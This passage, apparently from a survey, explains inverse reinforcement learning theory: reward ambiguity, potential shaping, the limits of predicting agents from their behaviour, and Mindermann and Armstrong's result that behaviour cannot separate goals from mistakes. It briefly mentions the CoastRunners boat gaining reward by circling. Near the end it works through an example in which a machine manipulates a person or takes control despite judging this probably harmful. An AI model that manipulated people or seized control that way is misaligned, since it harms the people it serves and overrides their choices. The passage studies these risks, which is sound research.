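If each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and the true reward R depends only on the state, the expert's ln π(a | s) equals R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). This has the same form as f, so g can represent the reward and h the value. Fu and colleagues proved that, under a further condition on how the states connect, g recovers the reward up to a constant. But if g may also depend on the action, the split between g and h is no longer unique, because a change in g can cancel any change in h, leaving f and the predicted behaviour the same.

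## Theory: different rewards can produce the same behaviour

Even with an exactly correct behavioural model and unlimited demonstrations, different reward functions could explain the same behaviour. The data would then narrow the reward function to a set of candidates, but not to a single one. This is called partial identifiability.

The simplest candidate is a reward of zero everywhere, which fits anything a perfectly rational driver might do. Ng and Russell's preference for large margins helps avoid it, but other candidates are harder to recognise.

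### Potential shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues described a way to change a reward function without changing which policy is best. The designer picks a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replaces the reward R with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

At each step, the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters, s′, and loses the potential of the state it leaves, s.

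These amounts cancel over a journey. Entering state s₁ adds γΦ(s₁), and leaving it one step later subtracts Φ(s₁), which discounting reduces to γΦ(s₁). The same happens in every later state, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. Every policy therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s₀). Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this preserves the ranking of all policies.

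Potential shaping can make a zero reward look meaningful. Suppose γ is 0.9, the town centre has a potential of 100 and everywhere else has a potential of 0. Shaping the zero reward then gives 90 points for entering the centre, −10 for each further step inside it and −100 for leaving. Every route that starts outside the centre still earns a total of 0 after discounting. For example, entering and leaving at the next step earns 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. An engineer who saw only the list of rewards might think that the driver wanted to visit the centre. The target points in CoastRunners had no such balancing penalty, so the boat could gain reward by going in circles.

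The ambiguity is large. In a task with 1,000 states and three actions in each, a reward function that depends on the state and the action consists of 3,000 numbers. Shaping leaves one number free for every state, or 1,000 in total, so behaviour can determine only the other 2,000.

The driver's consistency is another source of ambiguity. In the quiet-road example, doubling both values and halving β changes neither the predicted choices nor the 7-minute exchange rate, so a machine that only plans this driver's journeys can ignore the difference. But if it also had to weigh the driver's wishes against a passenger's, doubling the driver's values would make the driver's wishes count twice as much.

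### What each behavioural model recovers

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose judging ambiguity by whether it affects the intended application. If every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer in that application, nobody needs to choose among them. This depends on the application, since the candidates can agree on a route through the town where the demonstrations took place but disagree on a prediction for a different town.

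If the demonstrator always acts optimally, behaviour determines the optimal policies but usually not the ranking of the others. For example, if a driver always takes the motorway, we can't tell whether the ring road is better than a farm track. Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity exists in every environment except those with one state and two actions. It matters when a machine cannot follow the best policy exactly and has to use another. Even recovering the optimal policies requires a demonstrator who uses every action that is tied for best. If two roads are equally good and the driver always picks the same one, we can't tell whether the other is as good or worse.

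Inconsistent choices are more informative, because the frequency of each choice shows how much better one option is than another. Skalse and Abate analyse two models of such choices. Their Boltzmann-rational driver values each option as if all later choices will be perfect, while their maximum-entropy driver allows for later inconsistency. Under both models, behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and what they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Neither change affects how policies rank in the environment where the demonstrations took place, so with unlimited data and a correct model, IRL ranks every policy in that environment correctly. This substantially supports the identification premise.

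Under the maximum-entropy model, a short formula gives all the candidates that depend only on states and actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised every reward function that leads to a given policy π. Pick any number v(s) for each state and set

R(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where the expectation is over the next state. The value of an action, including what follows it, is then ln π(a | s) + v(s). The second term is the same for every action in a state, so the Boltzmann rule gives back exactly the probabilities in π.

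One permitted choice is to set v to zero everywhere, which leaves the reward ln π(a | s). For the driver who takes the quiet road on 75 percent of the 4-minute trips, this gives −0.29 for the quiet road and −1.39 for the main road. This reward fits the driver's behaviour perfectly but contains only the driver's habits written as logarithms. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that it assigns the same difference in value to any two policies as the true reward does, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Under those conditions, an exact clone of the demonstrator already contains everything that IRL could recover about the ranking of policies. IRL may still need fewer demonstrations, as it did in Abbeel and Ng's grid, but whether it recovers anything deeper than behaviour depends on whether its reward transfers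 to a changed environment.

The same formula produces a matching reward for every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability, so a perfect fit in one environment is no evidence that the demonstrator chooses the way the model assumes.

Economists met this problem in dynamic discrete choice models, which Kang proved equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL. Kang presents a 2002 theorem by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar as the classical result. If the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the private random amounts and the reward of one reference action in every state, observed choices determine all the other rewards. Without the reference action's reward, they determine only comparisons between actions.

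### From harmless to harmful ambiguity

Suppose an action leads to outcome x or outcome y with equal chance. One candidate reward function gives 10 for x and 0 for y, and another gives 0 for x and 10 for y. The action is worth 5 on average under both, so a demonstrator would choose it over a safe action worth 4 equally often under either function. If the environment changes so that the action always leads to x, it is worth 10 under the first function and 0 under the second. A machine that has learned the wrong function will then either take the action when it is worth 0 or choose the safe action when the other is worth 10.

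Skalse and Abate give a version with movement on a grid. The floor is slippery, so an attempt to go right is equally likely to end one square to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Moves in the other directions slip in the same way. One reward function might give 1 point for any of these three steps. Another might give −1 for the straight step and 2 for each diagonal step. Both average 1 point for trying to go right, and if steps to the left earn the opposite amounts, the two functions predict identical behaviour. When the floor is dry, every move goes straight, so a machine with the second function heads left.

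The general theorem is that if the transition probabilities differ between the two environments, even in a single state, then some reward functions that fit the demonstrations equally well are as far apart as possible in the new environment. Skalse and Abate measure this distance on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives upper and lower limits on worst-case regret.

This is a worst case, and a small change in the environment causes it only when the rewards are extreme. If the action leads to x 51 percent of the time, rewards of (0, 10) still make it worth 4.9, so the machine correctly prefers it to the safe action worth 4. Reversing the choice takes rewards such as −495 for x and 505 for y, which average 5 at even odds but −5 at 51 percent. A designer who can rule out such rewards can worry less about small changes. Skalse and Abate also outline how assuming that the true reward is probably simple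 could give a guarantee that holds with high probability. For this to work, the simple rewards that fit the data would have to agree in the new environment, and the designer would need to show that they do in each case.

Large changes are different, especially when they make new outcomes possible, because behaviour places no limit on the reward for something that could not have happened during the demonstrations. For example, if a barrier separated the two directions of traffic on every recorded road, a candidate reward can give any number of points for crossing into the oncoming lane.

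A change in the discount factor causes similar problems. With γ at 0.9, adding 90 to the reward for turning into a side street and subtracting 100 from the reward for the following step leaves the total discounted reward unchanged, because 0.9 × 100 = 90. For a machine that plans with γ at 0.95, the same changes would produce a net loss of 5, and with γ at 0.8, a net gain of 10. Larger changes of the same form could outweigh the rest of the reward function.

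Economists often infer preferences to predict behaviour under new conditions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied little, so past changes were no guide to the effects of cutting it. Gillingham and colleagues used data on how consumers owned and traded cars under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then simulated other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most Danes, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Because the tax had varied so little, these predictions depend heavily on the assumptions that the economists added to the behavioural data.

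### Demonstrations in several environments

In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguished two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity remains no matter which environments an observer studies, for example when one reward function is double another. Experimental ambiguity remains only because the observer has seen too few environments. The ambiguity between (10, 0) and (0, 10) is experimental, so demonstrations in more varied environments can resolve it.

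Suppose the observer also watches the demonstrator in an environment where the action leads to x 90 percent of the time. The action is worth 9 there if the rewards are (10, 0) and 1 if they are (0, 10), and the observer can tell which from how often the demonstrator chooses it. A 51 percent chance of x would also work in principle, but the two values would be 5.1 and 4.9. If the observer's estimate of the action's value were then wrong by 0.05, the inferred gap between x and y would be wrong by 5 points. With a 90 percent chance of x, the same error would shift the gap by only about 0.1.

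Cao and colleagues proved the general result for maximum-entropy behaviour. Demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. This rules out potential shaping too, because they assume that the reward depends only on the state and action, not on the outcome. Shaping such a reward uses the average potential of the next state, which depends on the transition probabilities. A shaped reward that fits the demonstrations in one environment will therefore usually not fit them in another.

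However, according to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a second environment does not help if the same altered reward can be produced by shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second. This is always possible when the alteration adds a constant to every reward, so a second environment can never reveal the constant. The constant is harmless if the machine cannot affect how long the task lasts. Otherwise it can matter a great deal, because an extra point for every step would encourage a car to keep driving and never arrive.

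The method also requires the reward to stay the same while the environment changes. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assumes the data come from two experts who share a reward function but face different dynamics. But two real drivers may want different things, and one driver may care more about comfort on a holiday than on the way to work.

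Demonstrations are hard to collect, so it helps to gather them where they will be most informative. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses the environment for each new batch. This suits settings where the environment is easy to change but each demonstration takes a skilled person's time, such as a laboratory that can change the mass or friction of the objects a robot handles, or a simulator that can change the road conditions.

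The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It first cycles through the available environments, collecting demonstrations, until its estimate of the weights is reasonably reliable. For each environment, it then calculates how sensitive the best policy is to errors in the weights, and compares this with what is already known from the earlier demonstrations. It collects the next batch of demonstrations in the environment where there is most left to learn. This gives priority to environments where a poorly known weight strongly affects behaviour.

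Villin and colleagues proved that after n rounds the worst shortfall across the available environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. The number of environments does not affect this rate, but it does affect their bound on how long the initial cycling lasts. In their experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The guarantee assumes that the features are right and that the expert's consistency is known. In an environment outside the available set, some error may remain however many demonstrations are added, because none of the available environments depends on the relevant part of the reward.

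### Fixing a reference point

When only one environment is available, the analyst can get a single reward function by adding an assumption. The usual one, used in Magnac and Thesmar's theorem, fixes the reward of a reference action, such as doing nothing, in every state. John Rust set a reference reward to zero in his model of when to replace an engine. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends the idea to any fixed average of the rewards in each state. Its method estimates the demonstrator's policy, then solves a linear equation for the only reward function that fits both the policy and the assumption.

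The result is unique, but it is correct only if the assumption is correct. Suppose the reward for waiting is zero everywhere except on the hard shoulder of a motorway, where it is −5 per step. With γ = 0.9, waiting there forever gives a total reward of −5 − 4.5 − 4.05 − … = −50. An analyst who assumes that the reward for waiting is always zero will still match the driver's behaviour, because the method shifts this −50 onto the actions that lead to the shoulder. If a lane change ends on the shoulder 10 percent of the time, its inferred reward will be too low by 0.9 × 0.1 × 50 = 4.5 points.

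On the original road, this correction exactly offsets the missing penalty for waiting. If engineers then redesign the junction so that the lane change never ends on the shoulder, the inferred reward still includes the 4.5-point penalty, and the machine may avoid a manoeuvre that is now harmless. The reference point doesn't affect how policies compare in the original environment, so nobody can tell from demonstrations there that it is wrong. It affects the result only in a new environment, where the designer needs the reward to be right.

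Outside evidence can replace part of the assumption. In medicine, for example, an analyst might use records of how patients fared under standard care to set the average reward in each state. The reference point is then measured, but the reward is no longer inferred from behaviour alone.

### Planning for a set of candidate rewards

A machine can also act without deciding which candidate is correct. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called PAGAR (Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward), which trains a policy against a whole set of reward functions. The set contains those under which the demonstrations score well, though not necessarily best. PAGAR looks for the policy π that minimises the largest regret over the set 𝓡:

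min over π of [ max over R in 𝓡 of ( max over π′ of J_R(π′) − J_R(π) ) ]

Here J_R(π) is the value of policy π under reward R. In practice, one part of the program searches for the reward on which the current policy does worst compared with a rival policy, and another part improves the current policy on that reward.

In a variant of the earlier example, the action always leads to x, and the candidates are (10, 0) and (0, 10). Taking the action has a regret of 0 under (10, 0) and 4 under (0, 10), while the safe action has regrets of 6 and 0. Taking the action with a probability of 60 percent gives an expected regret of 2.4 under either candidate, which is the lowest that can be guaranteed. A machine that committed to the wrong candidate would lose 4 or 6 points. The drawback of randomising is that the machine expects to lose 2.4 points even though a single question to the demonstrator might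 have revealed which candidate was true.

Zhou and Li report that PAGAR outperformed standard imitation methods on complex tasks with few demonstrations and in tests of transfer. Their theory requires the set to include at least one reward function that scores every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. If the set is too small, it may leave out all such functions, and if it is too large, no policy will do well on every function in it. They suggest starting with a small set and adjusting its size based on the trained policy's performance. Somebody has to judge that performance, so a procedure meant to learn from demonstrations also needs human evaluation.

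### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

The IRL theorems above assume that the observer knows the environment and that the demonstrator understands it correctly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) removes part of this assumption. It considers an observer who wants to predict what an AI system will do in a new environment and has seen the system's past decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility. This is considerably more information than demonstrations contain. The system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment, but the observer does not know what the system believes about why those effects occur.

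One of their examples is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also influences. In the original environment, 40 percent of patients have good blood pressure whichever treatment they receive. On A, 20 percent of patients have both a good result and good blood pressure, compared with 40 percent on B. The system is then used for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure.

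Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that both fit the original data exactly. Under the first, the second drug would lead to good results in 20 percent of patients on treatment A and 80 percent on treatment B. Under the other, it would do so in 80 percent on A and 40 percent on B. A system that maximises good results will choose B in the first case and A in the second, and its past behaviour does not show which treatment it will choose.

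They also prove exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. In the simplest case, where the system has no further information about the patient, an observer can rule out treatment A only if the lowest rate of good results the system might expect from treatment B is higher than the highest rate it might expect from A. The original data show what happens to the 40 percent of patients who already had good blood pressure, but the system might believe anything about how the other 60 percent would respond if the drug changed their blood pressure. Its expected rate of good results can therefore be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent for A, and from 40 to 100 percent for B. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Whenever the condition fails in this way, two sets of beliefs fit the same behaviour but lead to different decisions.

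An observer can predict the system's choice when the new environment resembles situations that were common in the old one. Suppose 90 percent of the original patients had good blood pressure, and among them treatment B worked for 90 percent and treatment A for 20 percent. B's overall success rate would then be at least 81 percent and A's at most 28 percent, so the observer could be certain that the system would not choose A.

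The same difficulty applies to human demonstrators. A driver who avoids a bridge may dislike bridges or believe that this one is closed, and a machine that knows the bridge is open should cross it only in the second case. Even knowing exactly what a person wants is not enough to predict their choices in a new place, because those choices also depend on what they believe about it.

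## Theory: telling a person's goals apart from their mistakes

The identifiability results for IRL assume that the analyst knows the behavioural model. Nobody knows it for real people, and assuming a different model can reverse the inferred goals. If the quiet-road driver is Boltzmann-rational, the recorded choices imply that quietness adds 2.56 to the reward and each extra minute subtracts 0.37. Now suppose instead that the driver is always more likely to choose the worse road (in the formula, β is −1 instead of 1). The same choices then imply that quietness subtracts 2.56 and each extra minute adds 0.37, so the driver dislikes quiet and enjoys delay but usually picks the road they like less.

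The two accounts make identical predictions for every trip, including an even split when the detour is 7 minutes, but they lead a machine to opposite choices. If the quiet road takes 30 minutes longer, a machine that uses the Boltzmann-rational account takes the main road, and one that uses the perverse account takes the quiet road. If the driver is really Boltzmann-rational, the second machine's choice leaves the driver worse off by the equivalent of 23 minutes. Hardly anyone would take the perverse account seriously, but the driver's choices do not rule it out, so rejecting it requires other grounds.

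### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, isolated this difficulty in what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The table covers every environment and includes the person's answers to every possible question, so the observer never lacks data. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers the problem wide open, and very tough even when the person makes fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

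The table is enough for imitation, since a machine can look up what the person would do and do it. Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour anyway, so he wants to know what else alignment requires. Although a more accurate model is better in most of machine learning, a perfectly accurate model of a driver includes the missed exits, and a machine that acts on it will miss them too. The machine can do better than the driver only if it has a model of the driver's mistakes to identify which behaviour to discard, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

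Suppose a machine always takes whichever road the quiet-road driver takes more often on that kind of trip. If the driver's less common choices are mistakes, the machine's choices are better than the driver's by the equivalent of 45 seconds per trip on average. But as Kang showed, the same percentages fit a driver who always chooses well and sometimes has a private reason to take the other road, such as needing petrol. In that case, the machine's choices are worse by the equivalent of 47 seconds per trip. The record of choices is the same in both cases, so no one can tell from it whether the machine is helping.

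We might try to improve on a hurried driver's choices without a model of mistakes by looking up what the driver would choose after a year of careful thought, but this still requires deciding what counts as a mistake. A year of study and a year of propaganda could lead to different choices, and the table does not show which are better, so someone has to decide which conditions improve a person's judgement.

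Existing error models are usually very simple, such as random noise in the record or Boltzmann-rational choice. Christiano objects that people are not rational agents plus some noise. Their decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution. The most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which is not the answer anyone is looking for. He doubts that a model of human imperfections would be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Ordinary training cannot produce a model of the imperfections either, because it rewards accurate prediction, which does not separate the good part of a decision from the bad part. Cognitive science might eventually solve the problem, but Christiano thinks it is more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

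### Any reward function fits any behaviour

In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave this difficulty a mathematical form. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, which gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it is a behavioural model that includes all of the person's biases and limitations. The observer knows the person's policy π perfectly, and a pair is compatible with it if

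p(R) = π

For every policy π and every reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, such as the one that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Knowing a person's behaviour completely therefore rules out no reward function. It barely restricts the planner either, since any planner that returns π for some reward function remains possible.

More environments helped with the ambiguities that remain when the behavioural model is known. They do not necessarily help here, because some planner will turn any given reward function into whatever the person does in the new environments too. In terms of probability, an observer who wants to learn about R from π needs to know

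P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. P(p) is the probability of each planner before the observer has seen any behaviour, and the left side is undefined until somebody supplies it. Maximum-entropy IRL in effect gives all of this probability to one planner. Mindermann and Armstrong compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is, unless one adds a further assumption.

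A machine that doesn't know the reward function can't rely on a cautious policy to do tolerably well under all of them. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for every policy, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

An extended version of the paper, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), gives a short proof that watching a person's behaviour does not improve the best guarantee on regret. The proof uses the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. If these earn 10 and −10, a policy that earns 4 has a regret of 6. If every reward changes sign, that policy earns −4 while the best policy earns 10, so its regret is 14. For any policy, the two regrets add up to 20, so at least one is 10 or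 more. Behaviour rules out neither reward function, so this limit still holds after watching the person.

The bound describes the worst case and does not show how likely it is. It also compares the machine with the best conceivable policy. A machine that copied the driver could have a large regret if the driver always chose badly, but the driver would be no worse off than before. The theorem does not undermine Abbeel and Ng's guarantee either, because that guarantee holds whatever the weights are, even if every sign is reversed. The theorem, like Christiano's argument, is a problem for a machine that tries to do better than the demonstrator.

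### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

The theorem that any reward function fits any policy is one of the "no free lunch" theorems, which usually stop being an obstacle once an analyst prefers simple hypotheses. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, but scientists choose a smooth one. The most general version of this preference, known as Occam's razor, defines an object's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One might expect the hypothesis that the driver likes quiet to be simpler than the hypothesis that the driver hates it and constantly errs.

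Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the razor fails here. They describe three pairs that fit any policy π but that nobody would accept as an account of a person:

- An indifferent planner with a reward of zero. The planner returns π whatever the reward, so the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- A greedy planner with a reward for following π. The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which is 1 for whatever the person does in that state and 0 for anything else.
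- An anti-greedy planner with the opposite reward. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, which is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

All actions would score equally for a machine that optimised the zero reward. It would copy the person if it optimised the greedy planner's reward, and do anything except what the person would do if it optimised the anti-greedy planner's reward.

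The three degenerate pairs count as simple because each is within a small constant of the length of the shortest compatible pair. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so adding a short instruction to a program for any compatible pair gives a program for the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than a million bits. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few lines of code, so it doesn't need to be much longer than that.

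A preference for simplicity also fails to separate a reward function from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function R as p treats −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so reversing both parts of a compatible pair gives another compatible pair whose description is only two minus signs longer. For example, the account in which the quiet-road driver hates quiet uses the same numbers as the sensible account, with opposite signs.

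The size of the constant matters because a common way of applying the razor halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so a reversed pair that took ten more bits would start out about a thousand times less likely. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the reversed pair is longer, because program length depends on the programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that one could invent a language in which the correct pair is the single character "0" and every other pair is extremely long. However, choosing a language because it favours the correct pair requires already knowing that pair. Their theorem instead assumes a language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list. Ordinary programming languages can do this, but defining a reasonable language in general is an open problem.

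Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as program length appears to penalise the greedy planner, which has to run the whole policy once for every available action to find the one that earns a point. But a few extra lines of code would let it recognise this kind of reward function and run the policy only once. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favours the zero reward, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy planner. Requiring both to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that combining an indifferent planner in some states with a greedy one in the rest could still meet this requirement.

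### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

These theorems leave open the possibility that the reasonable pair is the shortest of all. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that it is not, though their case is mostly qualitative. They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. Such a pair implies how far a person falls short of the best policy in every situation, so it must contain a great deal of detail about biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to get the size of such effects right. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because they imply that the person never falls short or, for the anti-greedy planner, falls short by one point at every step.

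People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, participants disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Any division of behaviour into goals and mistakes therefore seems to reflect the person making it as well as the behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong add that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for making this division but have not yet found one.

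Reviewers for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) raised some doubts about the argument in their published reviews. One wrote that the submitted version made a strong and unjustified assumption that the sensible pair is complex, but found the authors' later explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. The same reviewer saw little novelty in the regret bound and considered the result about simplicity the main contribution. Another complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on humans.

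In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the argument would work equally well against physics. Physicists look for laws and initial conditions that together produce everything that happens. This problem has degenerate answers too, such as an empty void with laws that list every event, or initial conditions that contain the list with laws that do nothing. The true laws are complicated and physicists have not finished finding them, yet many people expect simplicity to be enough to identify them, given sufficient data and computing power.

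Kokotajlo argued that showing the sensible pair to be complex is only half of what the argument needs. A person's behaviour is also complex, and the sensible pair could be the shortest way to generate it. The shortest program for each degenerate pair would then contain the sensible pair plus a few more lines, so a search for the simplest pair would find the sensible one first. Kokotajlo did not believe this hypothesis, but he thought Mindermann and Armstrong had given little reason to reject it.

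Armstrong replied that the sensible pair generates both the behaviour and a detailed account of the person's biases. He compared it to a compressed file that unpacks into two pictures. Such a file must be larger than one containing only the first picture, unless there is a simple way to derive the second from the first. Nobody has found a simple way to derive biases from behaviour, and Armstrong took this as evidence that there is none. Kokotajlo answered that this begged the question, because if the shortest program for the behaviour already contains the sensible pair, the account of biases requires no extra length. Kokotajlo seems right that the conjecture is unproven, though the long failure to find a simple derivation is some evidence for it.

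The reversed reward function is harder to dismiss, because a machine that has inferred a pair takes only the reward function and optimises it with its own planner. It discards the person's supposed habit of choosing badly, which had cancelled the reversed sign, so it pursues the opposite of what the person wants. Kokotajlo argued that a theory in any field has a twin with two inversions that cancel out, and that this does not make Occam's razor useless. But a physicist uses the laws and the initial conditions together, so the inversions cancel in every prediction.

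Simplicity seems to help with some judgements about motives. Kokotajlo gives the example of someone who claims to care about the poor but donates little, and does so conspicuously and ineffectively. One explanation is that this person wants to help the poor but has several separate failings that get in the way. Many observers would prefer the simpler explanation that the person wants to appear to care. However, Kokotajlo expects better theories of the mind to divide it into many components, with no obvious line between a planner and a reward function. People would then have to debate which components a machine should be faithful to and which it should try to surpass. His view on this is close to Christiano's.

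### Normative assumptions

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that IRL needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that no observation can establish. These assumptions direct the method towards good ways of dividing behaviour into goals and mistakes. One example is the assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which rules out the driver who hates quiet. The Boltzmann rule is a much stronger assumption because it specifies how much more often. Mindermann and Armstrong consider it too strong because it does not allow for systematic biases.

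Excluding bad explanations one at a time would not be enough. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong said that two bits of information could rule out the three degenerate pairs, but that others almost as bad would remain. An analyst who excluded all of those too would essentially have defined the right pair by hand.

Asking the driver only produces more behaviour, which Christiano's table already includes. A driver who claims to like quiet roads could be lying or mistaken, and a planner that reverses a person's choices can reverse the person's answers too. To count the answer as evidence, the machine must assume that people usually describe their wishes sincerely and fairly accurately. This assumption is sensible, though Mindermann and Armstrong note that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order.

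Looking inside the person's head would raise a similar problem. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. Her call is consistent with two exactly opposite reward functions. She may want to win the money and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger.

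If Alice were a computer program, her code might show which account was true. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50 percent, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50 percent. Reading the code this way works only if its labels mean what they appear to mean. A brain has no labels, so an observer would first have to work out what its internal signals represent.

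People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. The theorems apply to human observers as well as machines, so Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. The two researchers suggest looking for the smallest set of such assumptions that would let a machine learn the rest from data. Researchers who have inferred specific biases from behaviour made such assumptions by allowing only a few possible planners. Armstrong has also suggested that a machine with a good grasp of human concepts might need only a short instruction, such as to treat a certain collection of psychological research as roughly true.

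Someone has to choose these assumptions, whatever their source, and build them into the machine. So an IRL system that aims to do better than people still depends on a written judgement about what people's mistakes are, even if nobody writes a reward function. This counts against the strong claim that demonstrations can replace specification, but not against the weak claim that they reduce the error.

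Confusing a person's goals with their mistakes is more dangerous if the machine can change how the person behaves. For example, an advertising system might manipulate people into buying a product and then conclude that they like it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine might manipulate someone even if it assigns a low probability to this conclusion.

Suppose that leaving a person alone is worth 10 by the person's real wishes. The machine could instead make the person pursue a new goal that is much easier to satisfy. It gives a 10 percent probability that the person would then truly want the new goal, which would make the outcome worth 100, and a 90 percent probability that the person's real wishes would be the same as before, which would make the outcome worth 2. The expected value of interfering is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8, more than the 10 from leaving the person alone, so the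 machine interferes despite being 90 percent sure that this is harmful. Even a machine that knew the correct reward function would have a reason to take control from someone who made mistakes, because it could choose better by that function.

In *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, Armstrong (2022) summarises a later argument he developed with Rebecca Gorman that, whatever an AI's power or degree of alignment, it is better for it to learn preferences labelled as preferences than biases labelled as biases. This is hard to reconcile with relying on IRL to outperform people, since a machine cannot identify which behaviour reflects a preference without some information about which behaviour reflects a bias.

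### Where simple models of mistakes are good enough

Christiano concedes that goal inference is solvable in sufficiently narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their mistakes is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another. The driver clearly wants to arrive, and one who misses an exit and turns back at the next junction has almost certainly made a mistake. Inferring the goal still requires normative assumptions, but they are so uncontroversial that an engineer might not notice making them.

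He thinks the approach probably can't work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, because the consequences of these decisions extend beyond a simple domain. An official who widens a road may care more about motorists than pedestrians, may have misjudged how much traffic the road will attract, or may have given in to pressure. People who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether widening the road was a mistake.

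Christiano still considers learning from what people say and do a particularly promising approach, partly because researchers can build and test such systems now. He also allows that IRL in simple domains could become a building block for controlling more capable machines, though he expects that to require new ideas.

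## Theory: what happens when the model of the person is wrong

No behavioural model describes a real person exactly, so IRL can recover people's goals only if a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward. A model is misspecified when the demonstrator does not behave as it assumes. Some theorems imply that even a tiny misspecification can ruin the inference, while others show that the error in the inferred reward stays in proportion to the error in the model.

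### What an observer can misread

In an essay on IRL with wrong models, Steinhardt and Evans list three things an observer can get wrong about a person: the actions available to them, the information they have, and their plans that extend beyond the period the data covers.

An observer who wrongly thinks that an option was available to a person will conclude that the person chose to avoid it. For example, a learner driver whom the law bars from motorways will seem to dislike them. This is one kind of choice-set misspecification, which *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies in detail. Even deciding what counts as an action can require a judgement about motives. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. If a program labels the blow as an action, IRL will treat it as evidence of what the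 pilot values, although it may not be.

Mistakes about what a person knows are just as easy to make. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the observer assumes they knew the opening hours, it looks as if they wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it may appear to enjoy resetting it if the observer assumes they remember it.

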